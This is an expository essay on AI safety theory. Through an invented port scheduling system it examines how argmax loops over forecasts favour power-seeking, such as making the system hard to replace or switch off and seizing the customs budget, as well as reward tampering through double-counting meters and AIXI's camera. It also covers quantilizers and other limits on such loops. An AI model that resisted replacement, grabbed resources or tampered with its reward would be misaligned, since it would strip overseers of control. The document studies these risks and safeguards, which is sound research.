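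Douglas and colleagues tested retraining on two small games. In one, a model had to open a padlock with a 15-switch code. It had trained on experts who knew the whole code, but it could not see the part that changed from game to game. Retraining cut a measure of delusion from 1.39 to 0.18 but raised the success rate only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because the model still didn't know the hidden part. The other game was noughts and crosses against a random opponent, with a win scored as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Two rounds of retraining raised the average score of a model that went first from 0.71 to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell and then rose again, so the experiment is better evidence for the gain in performance than for the mechanism behind it.

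The repair makes the combined system a more coherent optimizer because the forecast for a first step now assumes that the same system will choose the later steps. In a theoretical analysis, Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and uses a learned model of its own behaviour to predict what it will do after that. If the agent plans five steps ahead, then once the self-model has learned this, the agent in effect plans ten steps ahead, and then further. Under additional assumptions, it converges to optimal planning with no limit on how far ahead it looks.

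That matters for an action such as a5, which makes the port's scheduling system hard to replace and might take many careful steps. A predictor trained on ordinary managers may forecast that the plan will fail halfway. A predictor retrained on the system's own record will not allow for such a failure. Douglas and colleagues suggest that developers might deliberately leave this error uncorrected, so that a powerful model underestimates which complicated plans it could carry out. This safeguard would be fragile, because retraining a model on its own outputs improves performance and developers already do it widely. Consequence-invariant training would rule out copying only the successes, but the predictor would still learn from the full records how well the loop chooses.

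### The meter and what it measures

A correct interventional forecast can still be a forecast of the wrong thing, as with the people who only looked happy on the cameras. Suppose the port measures its traffic with a counter at the gate, and somebody adds a candidate action that sets the counter to register every container twice. Under the usual schedule, the tampered counter would read 7.3 million at the end of the year, although only 3.65 million containers had passed through. If the target is the reading, the new action beats a5, the best of the other actions at 4.45 million. Interventional forecasts don't prevent this, because tampering does cause a high reading. If the target is the number of containers, tampering only ties with keeping the usual schedule, and a5 scores highest.

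Forecasting the state is harder, because training data contain readings and reports but seldom the state itself. For every recorded claim X, Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to include "X is true" among the explanations it considers. Training then gives the predictor practice at judging whether X is true even where no record settles it, and a user can ask about X directly. They assume that explanations in terms of facts will usually be favored because one fact can account for many reports, and they present this as something to test. They also acknowledge that a model might have knowledge it cannot express in words, which their method would not bring out. A port could treat its counter like the crane supplier's brochure, recording only what the counter showed and letting the predictor infer the number of containers.

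### Asking which action is best

One proposal for "reward-free agents" removes the loop over actions. Developers would train a model only to predict. They would then describe a situation and some goals to it, ask which action is best, and carry out the answer. In effect, the model would forecast which action people will consider best in hindsight. Supporters argue that such a model can't game a reward because it has none to maximize.

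The proposal removes reward from training, but the system still selects actions by their consequences. If the best action is the one with the highest expected value, the model can answer well only by comparing what different actions would lead to, or by having learned a shortcut that gives the same result. The port's loop makes this comparison visibly, but a reward-free agent would make it inside the model, where it would be hard to check.

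Approval in hindsight is also a measurement, and an action that misleads the managers may get more of it than an honest one, much as double counting produces a higher reading. Because the agent carries out whatever the model answers, two different answers could each prove correct if people would come to approve of whichever action the agent took. Bengio and colleagues leave such choices to the scaffold's audited criteria. If the model is asked the question without those criteria, the choices depend on whatever tendencies it picked up in training.

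The proposal's real advantage is its broader target. Looking back on the year, managers would probably not judge a5 the best action, however many containers it moved. But a loop could also use that target by forecasting the managers' verdict on each action, and people could still inspect the candidate actions and their scores.

### A loop with the wrong forecast

A loop that uses the evidential forecast keeps the regular crew, so the port handles 1,200 fewer containers a day than it could. The loop still chooses by forecast, and its choices still respond to the effects of actions. If better equipment let the relief crew clear 10,000 containers on emergency days instead of 6,000, that crew's average in the records would rise from 7,000 to 10,200, and the loop would call it in. By the functional definition, the combined system is goal-directed but bad at reaching its target.

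Being bad at raising the container count does not make the system reliably safer. The evidential forecast underrates actions that people took in bad times and overrates those they took in good times. If only thriving ports had ever taken control of their customs budgets (a4), the forecast for a4 would be high because those ports were already thriving, and the loop might choose a4 even where it did nothing to raise the count.

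## Why maximizing forecasts could favour gaining power

With correct interventional forecasts, the port's loop would no longer choose a4, control of the customs budget, just because thriving ports had once done the same. It would still choose a5, which makes the scheduling system hard to replace or switch off, because a5 has the highest accurate forecast for one year. The general argument that argmax loops favour power runs as follows:

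1. The target depends on events that come after the action. A year's container count depends on a year of later decisions.
2. Some actions change who makes those later decisions, or what resources they have.
3. An accurate predictor takes this into account in its forecast for each action.
4. The argmax returns the action with the highest forecast.

Some more invented figures show how this works for a5. Suppose the port clears 4.55 million containers in a year if the present system keeps running and improving the schedule, and 2.55 million if a slower system takes over. If $p$ is the probability that the present system keeps running, the forecast in millions is

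$$4.55\,p + 2.55\,(1-p)$$

Under the usual schedule $p$ is 0.55, which gives 3.65 million. Action a5 raises $p$ to 0.95, which gives 4.45 million. Its only other effect is that the port handles about 100 fewer containers on the first day.

The formula has no term for survival, so the loop favours keeping the system running only if that leads to a higher value of the target. If the managers were about to install a better system that would clear 5 million containers, a higher $p$ would lower the forecast, and the loop would favour actions that made the present system easier to replace. But keeping the present system running will often help the target, because a running system chooses every later action to increase it, while the people or systems that might replace it usually have other aims too. Control of the customs budget also helps, because the system can spend the money on whatever turns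 out to be delaying containers.

### Which systems count as planners

The argument applies only to systems that choose actions by looking ahead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls this agentic planning and defines it as making and executing plans, in pursuit of objectives, based on models of the world. DeepMind's MuZero qualifies because it learns a model of a game, such as chess or Go, and uses it to plan its moves. Thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill don't qualify, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request, unless it chooses its words to promote objectives of its own.

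Carlsmith allows a planner to be made up of many interacting parts, none of which plans. The port's system fits this description, because the predictor, the loop, and the staff or software that carry out the chosen action make and execute plans only together.

Planning alone does not lead to power-seeking, as MuZero illustrates. Carlsmith's argument also requires strategic awareness, meaning that the planner's model covers what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people and the real world. A system has it if its model could predict, about as well as a person could, what would happen if the system tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, lacks strategic awareness because its model covers only the Go board. The port's predictor has it because its forecast for a5 covers what would happen if the system tried to prevent shutdown. A better predictor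 therefore makes the combined system more strategically aware, even if nobody changes the loop.

### Retargetability

The port's table shows one target that favours a5. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, ask how a system's choices vary across many targets. One of their examples comes from the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die at once, or go right and then reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the scores 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes:

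| Score for death | Score for cherry | Score for apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | right |

Four of the six assignments favour staying alive. Each assignment in which death scores highest can be turned into two in which survival is best, by swapping death's score with the cherry's or the apple's. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if swaps like these change its choice in this way. A player who goes left whatever the scores is not retargetable. In general, if one option leads to $n$ copies of the outcomes that another leads to, at least $n$ times as many assignments favour the first option as favour the second.

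The port's loop is retargetable by construction, because the scoring rule $U$ is one of its inputs. The managers can swap the scores of two outcomes by editing one line, and the loop may then return a different action, although nobody has changed the predictor. *Math for AI safety* has a blunter illustration, a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb depending on its goal. The predictor by itself is not retargetable in this sense, since it never sees $U$. (A question about a5 does have to say what the system will aim for afterwards, so a new target changes the question.)

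Suppose the managers can either replace the scheduling system, which fixes one outcome for the year, or leave it running, which lets the loop bring about any one of three others. If the four outcomes have different scores and every ranking is equally likely, there is a three in four chance that the best outcome requires the system to keep running.

Making the loop less thorough doesn't remove this tendency. Turner and Tadepalli prove that it holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected scores. In the Pac-Man example, if the rule picks at random among outcomes scoring at least 3, Pac-Man always survives under two of the six assignments and survives half the time under the other four. Even if the rule picks the lowest-scoring outcome, Pac-Man survives under four of the six.

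Whether a system tends to seek power also depends on its ability. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, far more final screens lie outside the first room than inside it, so a perfect planner that scores only the final screen would leave the room under most scorings. DQN, an early game-playing algorithm, explored too poorly to leave under any scoring, so changing the scoring could not retarget it to leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will be more retargetable and therefore more likely to seek power. An argmax loop gets the planning ability it needs from an accurate predictor, if the candidate set contains the relevant actions.

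The tendency depends on what the rule scores. Suppose only one of five possible first moves in Montezuma's Revenge keeps the player alive. A rule that scores moves will usually pick one of the other four, while a rule that scores outcomes will usually pick the one that avoids death. Turner and Tadepalli regard rules that score moves as less worrying but also less useful. The port's loop scores outcomes, because it counts cleared containers regardless of how they were cleared.

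### AIXI

AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, takes a predictor and a search over actions to their theoretical limit. It assumes unlimited computing power, so nobody can build it. Its predictor considers every program that could be producing its observations and rewards, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that short explanations count most. At step $k$ it chooses

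$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $o$ and $r$ are observations and rewards, and $m$ is the last step AIXI considers. The final sum is the predictor, which has no goal. It runs over every program $q$ that would produce the whole history of observations and rewards in response to those actions. The alternating maxima and sums to its left are an exhaustive search, which assumes that AIXI will also choose the best action at every later step. The search itself contains no information about the world.

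AIXI's target is a reading, the number that arrives on its reward channel, so it has the same problem as the port's gate counter. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau studied agents modelled on AIXI that could rewrite their own inputs. They argued that the reward-maximizing version would set its reward to the maximum and then behave like an agent whose only task is to survive, because the reward continues only while the agent survives. Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably intervene in how it gets its reward. They imagined a box that displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera that reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. The agent's past data fit two explanations equally well, that reward follows the box and that reward follows the camera. The agent can easily test them by putting a piece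 of paper with a high number in front of the camera. If the second explanation is right, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from removing the paper.

Even AIXI does not always favour survival. In 2016 Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter treated death as a state with a permanent reward of zero. If all other rewards are negative, the agent does better by dying. They showed that adding a constant to all the rewards could turn a suicidal agent into a self-preserving one. The port's formula has the same structure, since the loop favours a higher $p$ only when a year with the present system scores better than a year without it.

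### Random goals and even odds

Much of the philosophical debate concerns agents whose goals nobody knows. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. The port example shows why. The lead a5 has over keeping the schedule depends on the rule that more containers are better. If the yearly totals were scored at random, so that 3.1 million might be the best total and 4.4 million the worst, a5 would have no advantage.

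This is compatible with the Pac-Man result because Pac-Man has a later choice to make. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take each day's prize or wait for the next day's. If there are five prizes and Sia's desires are random, the first is the best only one time in five, so Sia usually waits. Gallow therefore accepts that random desires favour actions that leave more choices open. They also favour actions that leave less to chance and, in many simple cases, keeping one's present desires.

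Gallow denies that these tendencies amount to a drive for survival or resources. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so Sia will probably play. The example is unusual because the safe option keeps Sia alive with nothing left to decide. A port's scheduling system normally has more choices while it is running than after somebody has switched it off. But Gallow is right, as the example shows, that nobody can tell whether Sia will favour survival or resources without looking at the particular decision.

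Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what is useful to have from what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would be useful, for example, but becoming one would take too much time. The loop also accounts for an action's downsides, but only those that affect its target, and for a5 these are tiny compared with a gain of 800,000 containers over the year.

Gallow also allows Sia to care about the actions themselves. For example, an agent that wants to calculate digits of π might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize resources. Gallow proves that, with such preferences allowed, Sia has at least a one-in-four chance of choosing each of three available actions. This result does not apply to a bare argmax loop, because its $U$ scores only the outcome.

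Thorstad objects more directly to counting goals, arguing that an agent maximizes the scores it has, not rearrangements of them. An agent whose scores favour shutdown will shut down, even if most rearrangements of those scores would favour staying on. The counting argument can be used to predict what real agents will do only if slightly different training could easily have produced one of those rearrangements, and Thorstad finds little support for that claim.

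He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If the network is large enough, the counting argument implies that most goals favour entering Dreamland, so designers would have an easy way to make agents harmless. If instead a sophisticated agent would see that these states are much alike and value them alike, then counting states is also weak evidence about shutdown.

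This is a strong objection to counting, but it doesn't affect the port's arithmetic. Somebody could divide "the managers replace the system" into a thousand outcomes by the colour of the new server, but $U$ would still give the same score to any two with the same container count. The port argument compares forecasts under a single known scoring rule, so it doesn't depend on most goals favouring a5.

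The same reply works against two other objections. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two leading accounts supports its dangerous versions. An argmax loop doesn't need such an account because it only compares the forecasts for its candidates. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, a loop whose present $U$ counts containers will avoid a change to $U$ that lowers the forecast count.

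### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney wrote partly in reply to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In his formal model, an agent has more power if it can produce a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Tarsney assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and that its goals are unknown. If one action leaves open every option that another does and more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to prefer the first. If the first action expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will prefer it under practically every goal and will accept some risk to gain the extra power.

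Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a surviving agent could do nothing and get much the same result as a destroyed one, but it also has other options. Information also fits when the agent gives up nothing to get it, because the agent can always ignore what it learns.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with a random goal is more likely to prefer. In a small version of his proof, there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. An easily pleased agent, which gives three outcomes a score of 1 and the fourth a score of 0, expects a score of 1 from the first option and 5/6 from the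 second. A demanding agent, which gives a score of 1 to only one outcome and 0 to the rest, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Ranking the two options by power therefore can't predict both agents' choices.

This severely limits what somebody who doesn't know an agent's goals can predict from instrumental convergence. The limit matters less to the port's managers, who wrote $U$ and can work out which option scores higher. A regulator deciding whether ports in general may run such loops would not know every $U$, so they would be closer to the position Tarsney describes.

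The gap in the ranking disappears near absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so whatever the agent's goal, no other position could have a higher expected score. Tarsney adds that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence therefore lets us predict more about an AI with a good chance of such power than about one in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good options.

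Thorstad, who demands evidence of catastrophe, points out that the original theorems, by Turner and others in 2021, concern agents that avoid shutdown, and that the step from there to taking resources from everyone else was a conjecture. More power for one agent doesn't always mean less for others. In Tarsney's example, the people ordering a pizza together are all so deferential that any one of them could decide the toppings. Action a5 is different because the system's hold on its position conflicts directly with the managers' power to replace it, though only over one port's schedule.

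### The goals people would enter

People don't enter random goals, so the goals they enter could favour gaining power more or less often than random goals would. Tarsney says he has given no reason to think that the final goals of real AI systems will be close to random, and they could turn out to be benign.

Many everyday goals give little reason to seek power. Gallow's example is an agent whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible. Acquiring resources first would only delay the milk. The port's one-day target is similar. Goals such as profit, market share or containers per year give more reason to seek power because more is always better, success depends on many later decisions, and money and continued operation nearly always help. Businesses would also pay to have a machine pursue these goals. Experiments are needed to find out how often systems with such goals actually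 seek power.

Other values can restrain the pursuit of power, as in Thorstad's example of the bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that a state can seek power without wanting to obliterate its rivals, because it may care at least a little about their people. Thorstad expects something similar of language models. He told OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that this would cause needless harm.

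That is evidence about a model that answers directly. In an argmax loop, the predictor would only have to forecast how soon each plan would produce a cure. It might correctly predict that people would find the infections monstrous, but this would affect the choice only if the outrage delayed the cure or if someone had included it in $U$.

Writing such values into $U$ is harder than it looks. Suppose the port's managers deduct a million containers from the score of any action that makes the system harder to replace. The score for a5 falls to 3.45 million, so the loop instead returns a4, control of the customs budget, which scores 4.30 million.

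## How the range of candidate actions changes what is chosen

Instead of adjusting the scores of a4 and a5, the port's managers could leave both actions off the list. The loop can only return an action that it compares. With containers cleared in one year as the target, the choice depends on the candidate set as follows:

| Candidate set | Action returned | Forecast for the year (thousands) | Probability of serious harm |
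|---|---|---|---|
| a1 to a3 | a3: extend the night shift | 3,900 | 0.005 |
| a1 to a4 | a4: take control of the customs budget | 4,300 | 0.03 |
| a1 to a5 | a5: make the system hard to replace or switch off | 4,450 | 0.20 |

All three rows use the same predictor and target. Adding a candidate can never lower the best forecast, because the loop can still return the previous choice. Here each addition also makes serious harm at least six times as likely, but the formula doesn't require that. A harmless plan with a forecast of 4.5 million would have displaced a5 if it had been added.

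### Measuring selection pressure

One way to measure how strongly a search selects is to count bits. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed taking the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, then the base-2 logarithm of its reciprocal. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good, so reaching it takes 2 bits. Picking the best of $N$ equally likely candidates takes $\log_2 N$ bits.

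How much better the winner is depends on how widely the candidates' forecasts vary, so the number of bits doesn't indicate it. If the forecasts follow a normal distribution, the best of $N$ lies on average about $(0.2069 \ln \ln N + 0.942)^4$ standard deviations above the mean (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*).

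| Candidates | Bits | Expected best (standard deviations above the mean) | Largest possible divergence from the source (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.54 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.51 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 3.24 | 5.91 |

Suppose the forecasts for the port's ordinary scheduling plans average 3.65 million containers, with a standard deviation of 100,000. The highest of ten forecasts would then be about 3.80 million, the highest of 100 about 3.90 million, and the highest of 1,000 about 3.97 million. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* puts the highest of ten billion draws at about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean, or 4.29 million containers, which is still slightly less than the forecast for a4.

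Actions a4 and a5 work by changing who controls the port's later decisions, and comparing more scheduling plans would practically never turn up anything that scores as high. The loop can choose a4 or a5 only if they are on the list of candidates, and a longer list makes that more likely. If one proposal in 100 is a5, ten proposals include it 10 per cent of the time, 100 proposals include it 63 per cent of the time, and 300 include it 95 per cent of the time.

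The last column of the table measures how far the winners differ from the source of the candidates. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the loop returns each action exactly as often as the source proposes it. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits. For the best of $N$ draws,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{winners} \,\|\, \text{source}) \;\le\; \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

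Many papers had treated this formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* that it is only an upper bound. In their example, a source has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. However many draws the loop compares, the divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, the value when the loop always returns the better output, but the formula keeps growing with $N$.

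Divergence has a similar upper limit in the port example. If 1 per cent of proposals are a5, a loop that always returns a5 has a divergence of $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats, and drawing more proposals cannot raise it. This equals 6.6 bits, the same as a single good move in Bengio's Go example. A limit on selection pressure would therefore have to be very tight to exclude a5.

If the forecasts were inaccurate, a wider search would also tend to select plans whose forecasts were too high. Suppose 1,000 plans were equally good and their forecasts had random errors with a standard deviation of 100,000 containers. The chosen plan's forecast would then be about 324,000 containers too high on average. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) likewise stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that choosing the best of $N$ works only as well as the score that ranks the candidates.

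### Short lists that contain many plans

A short list of actions becomes a long list of plans if the loop chooses several actions in a row. With $|A|$ actions at each of $k$ steps, there are $|A|^k$ sequences. A port that chooses one of its five actions every month for a year has $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, possible sequences. As in the Go example, the loop can find the best sequence by comparing only five actions a month, if the forecasts account for its later choices.

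Written plans widen the set even more. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{400}$ possible texts of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but a language model that writes the candidates gives almost any text some small probability, so the candidate set has no clear boundary. A plan's wording can also conceal its effects. "Sign a ten-year exclusive contract for the scheduling system" looks like routine purchasing, but it could have the same effect as a5. A manager who allowed only purchasing, staffing and berth plans would still allow it. Checking each plan's forecast harm might catch it.

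A single action can also start another search. Veedrac, an online writer, gives a fictional example in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*. Someone builds a text predictor that has no wants, keeps no memory between queries and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking at a time. They ask it for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it outputs a plan to buy them online. They ask for a better way, and it returns a short script. The script queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code.

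In the story, the builder reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then considers what might have happened if the builder had run it. The script might have crashed or placed many unwanted orders. With a capable enough model, some of the new programs might have begun to coordinate the others, store their results in a database and shut down duplicates. Together, the programs would have formed a system that relentlessly pursued paperclips, although the model inside it was no smarter than before and still had no wants.

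Veedrac's explanation requires no hidden motive. Training made the model good at answering questions, and a script that tries many ideas happens to be a good answer to this question. Forbidding the model to call itself doesn't solve the problem, because it can recommend a script that calls another model.

Veedrac concludes that every sufficiently capable model will eventually kill people through agents. The story doesn't come close to establishing that, since its later stages are guesses and the builder could stop the process by reading a few lines of code. But the first stage applies directly to an argmax loop. Suppose the port's managers remove a5 from the list, and a language model that suggests candidates adds a6, which gives a planning program full control of the port for a year. If that program would make the scheduling system hard to replace, an accurate forecast for a6 will be close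 to 4.45 million, and the loop will return a6. The list still has five entries, but one of them includes everything the planning program could do.

### Candidates from a generator trained on success

Many systems get their candidates from a language model that developers have already trained to produce high-scoring ones, so part of the search happens before the loop starts. OpenAI reports in *Measuring Goodhart's law* that, in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning could typically move a model about 10 nats from its starting point before the results got worse by the standard the researchers cared about. Moving as far by picking the best of several outputs from the original model would take about 60,000 outputs. OpenAI cautions that nats from the two methods are not fully equivalent, so the figure is only a rough guide to how much searching the training replaced.

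The port could produce the same effect by retraining on its own choices. Suppose ordinary managers propose a5 in 1 per cent of cases. A loop that compares four of their proposals returns a5 about 4 per cent of the time. Now suppose the port trains a generator to imitate the loop's choices, has the loop compare four proposals from that generator, and repeats the process twice more. If the imitation is perfect, the share of a5 rises to 15, then 47, then 92 per cent. An auditor who only counted candidates would miss this change, because the loop never compares more than four proposals at once. Yet by the end it selects as hard as a loop that compares $4^4 = 256$ proposals from the original managers.

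### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI (formerly the Singularity Institute), proposed replacing the argmax with a rule that limits how far the choice can move from ordinary behaviour. She called a system that follows this rule a quantilizer. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), it starts with a distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the distribution, and picks at random from that fraction.

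Suppose the port's managers would ordinarily propose a1 to a5 with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01, and the port sets $q$ to 0.25. The one-year forecast ranks a5 first, then a4, then a3. To make up a total probability of 0.25, a5 and a4 contribute their full 0.01 and 0.04, and a3 contributes the remaining 0.20. Dividing each contribution by 0.25 gives the probabilities in the second column. The third column gives the probabilities for a loop that draws four ordinary proposals and returns the one with the highest forecast.

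| | Ordinary proposals | Top-quarter quantilizer | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| a2 | 30% | 0% | 21% |
| a3 | 25% | 80% | 57% |
| a4 | 4% | 16% | 15% |
| a5 | 1% | 4% | 4% |
| Average forecast (thousands) | 3,786 | 3,986 | 3,948 |
| Probability of serious harm | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.015 |

No action is more than four times as likely under the quantilizer as in ordinary proposals. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the general limit as

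$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

where $D(a)$ is the ordinary probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ is its probability under the quantilizer. Taylor's guarantee follows from this. If every action has some cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

A top-quarter quantilizer therefore does at most four times as much harm, on average, as ordinary behaviour. In the port, serious harm becomes a little over three times as likely. The guarantee is useful because it holds even if nobody knows which actions are harmful or why. The same limit applies to picking the best of four draws, because an action can be chosen only if it is drawn, and the chance of that is at most four times its ordinary probability. A commenter on *Explained Simply* recommends this as an easier method that is almost as good.

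The protection comes more from the ordinary distribution than from random choice. Turner and Tadepalli showed that random choice alone leaves most of the tendency toward power in place. If managers would hand the port to a planning program only once in 10,000 cases, the quantilizer will choose a6 at most four times in 10,000, however high the forecast. MIRI applies this argument to the worry that a system told to do well enough might build a maximizer to do the job. Building one would count as doing well enough, but a quantilizer will rarely do it if the ordinary distribution gives it a very low probability.

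The ordinary distribution therefore has to be good. Another commenter on *Explained Simply* asks whether a superintelligence could fill the list with thousands of versions of a dangerous action. That would work if the rule counted entries, since 96 versions of a5 alongside a1 to a4 would fill the top quarter of a list of 100. The quantilizer uses probability instead, so all the versions would share the 0.01 that managers give to a5. But if the probabilities came from a generator trained on past winners, the limit would be relative to what that generator tends to propose, and we could infer little from the guarantee about how the port compares with its human managers.

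MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilizers do badly when they choose repeatedly. Suppose making the system irreplaceable takes ten steps, and managers would take each step a quarter of the time. They would complete all ten by chance about once in a million attempts. If each step has the highest forecast when its turn comes, a top-quarter quantilizer always takes it, and so always completes all ten. If the port instead applied the rule once to whole ten-step plans, the probability would stay below four in a million, but the port would have to estimate how likely managers are to follow each plan.

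Carey shows that the guarantee also depends on what the designers left out of the score. The guarantee holds if the omitted considerations can make an action much worse than its score suggests, but only slightly better. If they could also make actions better without limit, ordinary behaviour might be acceptable only because a few wonderful actions offset some terrible ones. A quantilizer could drop the wonderful actions and keep the terrible ones, so only plain imitation would have a guarantee.

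Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games where the score differed from what the designer wanted, with mixed results. In one game, a simulated robot was supposed to hop forward, but the score measured how far it leaned forward, and a reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than reinforcement learning in all three games. They clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping game, and only when they copied the top 1 per cent of demonstrations. They did somewhat worse than imitation in a pinball game, even though it was the only one of the three to which the guarantee applied. The quantilizers were neural networks that learned from a limited number of demonstrations, so they only approximated the rule.

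It isn't clear how easy it would be to build a quantilizer for serious use. One commenter on *Explained Simply* thinks one would be easy to build from a language model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, but expects it to perform too poorly to be worth using. One writer, replying to a reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, called training a quantilizer an open problem.

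### The cost of a narrower choice

The port's top-quarter quantilizer clears about 200,000 more containers a year than ordinary managers, while the unrestricted loop clears 664,000 more. But most of the unrestricted loop's gain comes from making the system hard to replace, which the managers presumably don't want. A loop restricted to a1, a2 and a3 clears 3.90 million containers with a 0.005 probability of serious harm, while the quantilizer clears 3.99 million with a probability of 0.017. If the managers can recognize the dangerous actions, excluding them is safer than using a quantilizer, which only makes them rare. A quantilizer is more useful when nobody knows which actions are dangerous.

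The larger drawback of a fixed list is that it leaves out good ideas nobody has had yet. Perhaps letting ships book their arrival times would clear 4.5 million containers a year without affecting anyone's control of the port, but a loop over three familiar actions would never evaluate that option. The obvious remedy is to let a language model propose plans, though this also brings back plans like a5 and a6.

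Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that society can get nearly all the benefits of advanced AI without a single system that searches over everything. He expects AI to develop as a large collection of services, each performing a particular task, including developing new services. He gives the example of a language translator, which could become superhuman and remain safe. It can know a great deal about the world without having any task beyond translation. In his view, optimizing a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, so strong optimization can narrow what a system does.

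In the port, one service could assign berths, another could plan shifts and a third could suggest improvements for people to consider. The berth service alone might have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ candidates, the number of ways to assign 20 ships to 20 berths. Picking out the best one takes 61 bits, far more than picking a5 from a list of five. Yet every candidate is an assignment of ships to berths, and none of them directly gives the service control of the customs budget.

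Drexler also thinks that general-purpose agents would offer no compelling value over such services, and that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. I am less confident about the second claim, because a port that let its system choose among budgets, contracts and staffing plans could gain an advantage over one that only let it assign berths.

Drexler accepts that such services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions under which a collection of services would start to behave like an agent need further study.

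Narrow search can therefore keep a system close to an ordinary tool, but the number of candidates is a poor guide to whether it will. The berth service compares quintillions of options and can do little besides move ships around, while the port's original loop compared five and selected an action that made it hard to replace. Even the berth service could have wider effects if its target were containers cleared in a year, because an accurate forecast would include how berth assignments affect people. Some assignments might favour a shipping company whose director votes on whether to keep the system, and a 61-bit search could find them. The service would be much less likely to select them if its target were something like the total time that ships wait this week.

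## How the time horizon of the forecast changes what is chosen

A shorter target also makes the port's original loop less risky, even when all five actions are candidates. The table compares each forecast, in thousands of containers, with the one for a3, the longer night shift.

| Action | First day, compared with a3 | Whole year, compared with a3 |
|---|---|---|
| a1: keep the schedule | −0.9 | −250 |
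| a2: reorder the berths | −0.5 | −120 |
| a3: extend the night shift | 0 | 0 |
| a4: take control of the customs budget | −1.1 | +400 |
| a5: make the system hard to replace or switch off | −1.0 | +550 |

The loop returns a3 with a one-day target, even though a4 and a5 are available, and returns a5 with a one-year target. Gaining control makes the first day's result worse and later results better, so a one-day target includes the loss but leaves out the gain.

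A short forecast horizon doesn't remove every reason to resist shutdown. If the managers planned to switch the system off at noon, an accurate one-day forecast for a5 would include the containers the system could clear that afternoon. Keeping control raises the forecast only if the benefit arrives before the target date.

### The break-even point

If an action loses $c$ containers today and gains $b$ containers on every later day, compared with the best alternative, its net gain over a target of $T$ days is $b(T-1) - c$. When $c$ is 1,000 and $b$ is 100, the action breaks even over a target of 11 days and does better than the alternative over any longer target.

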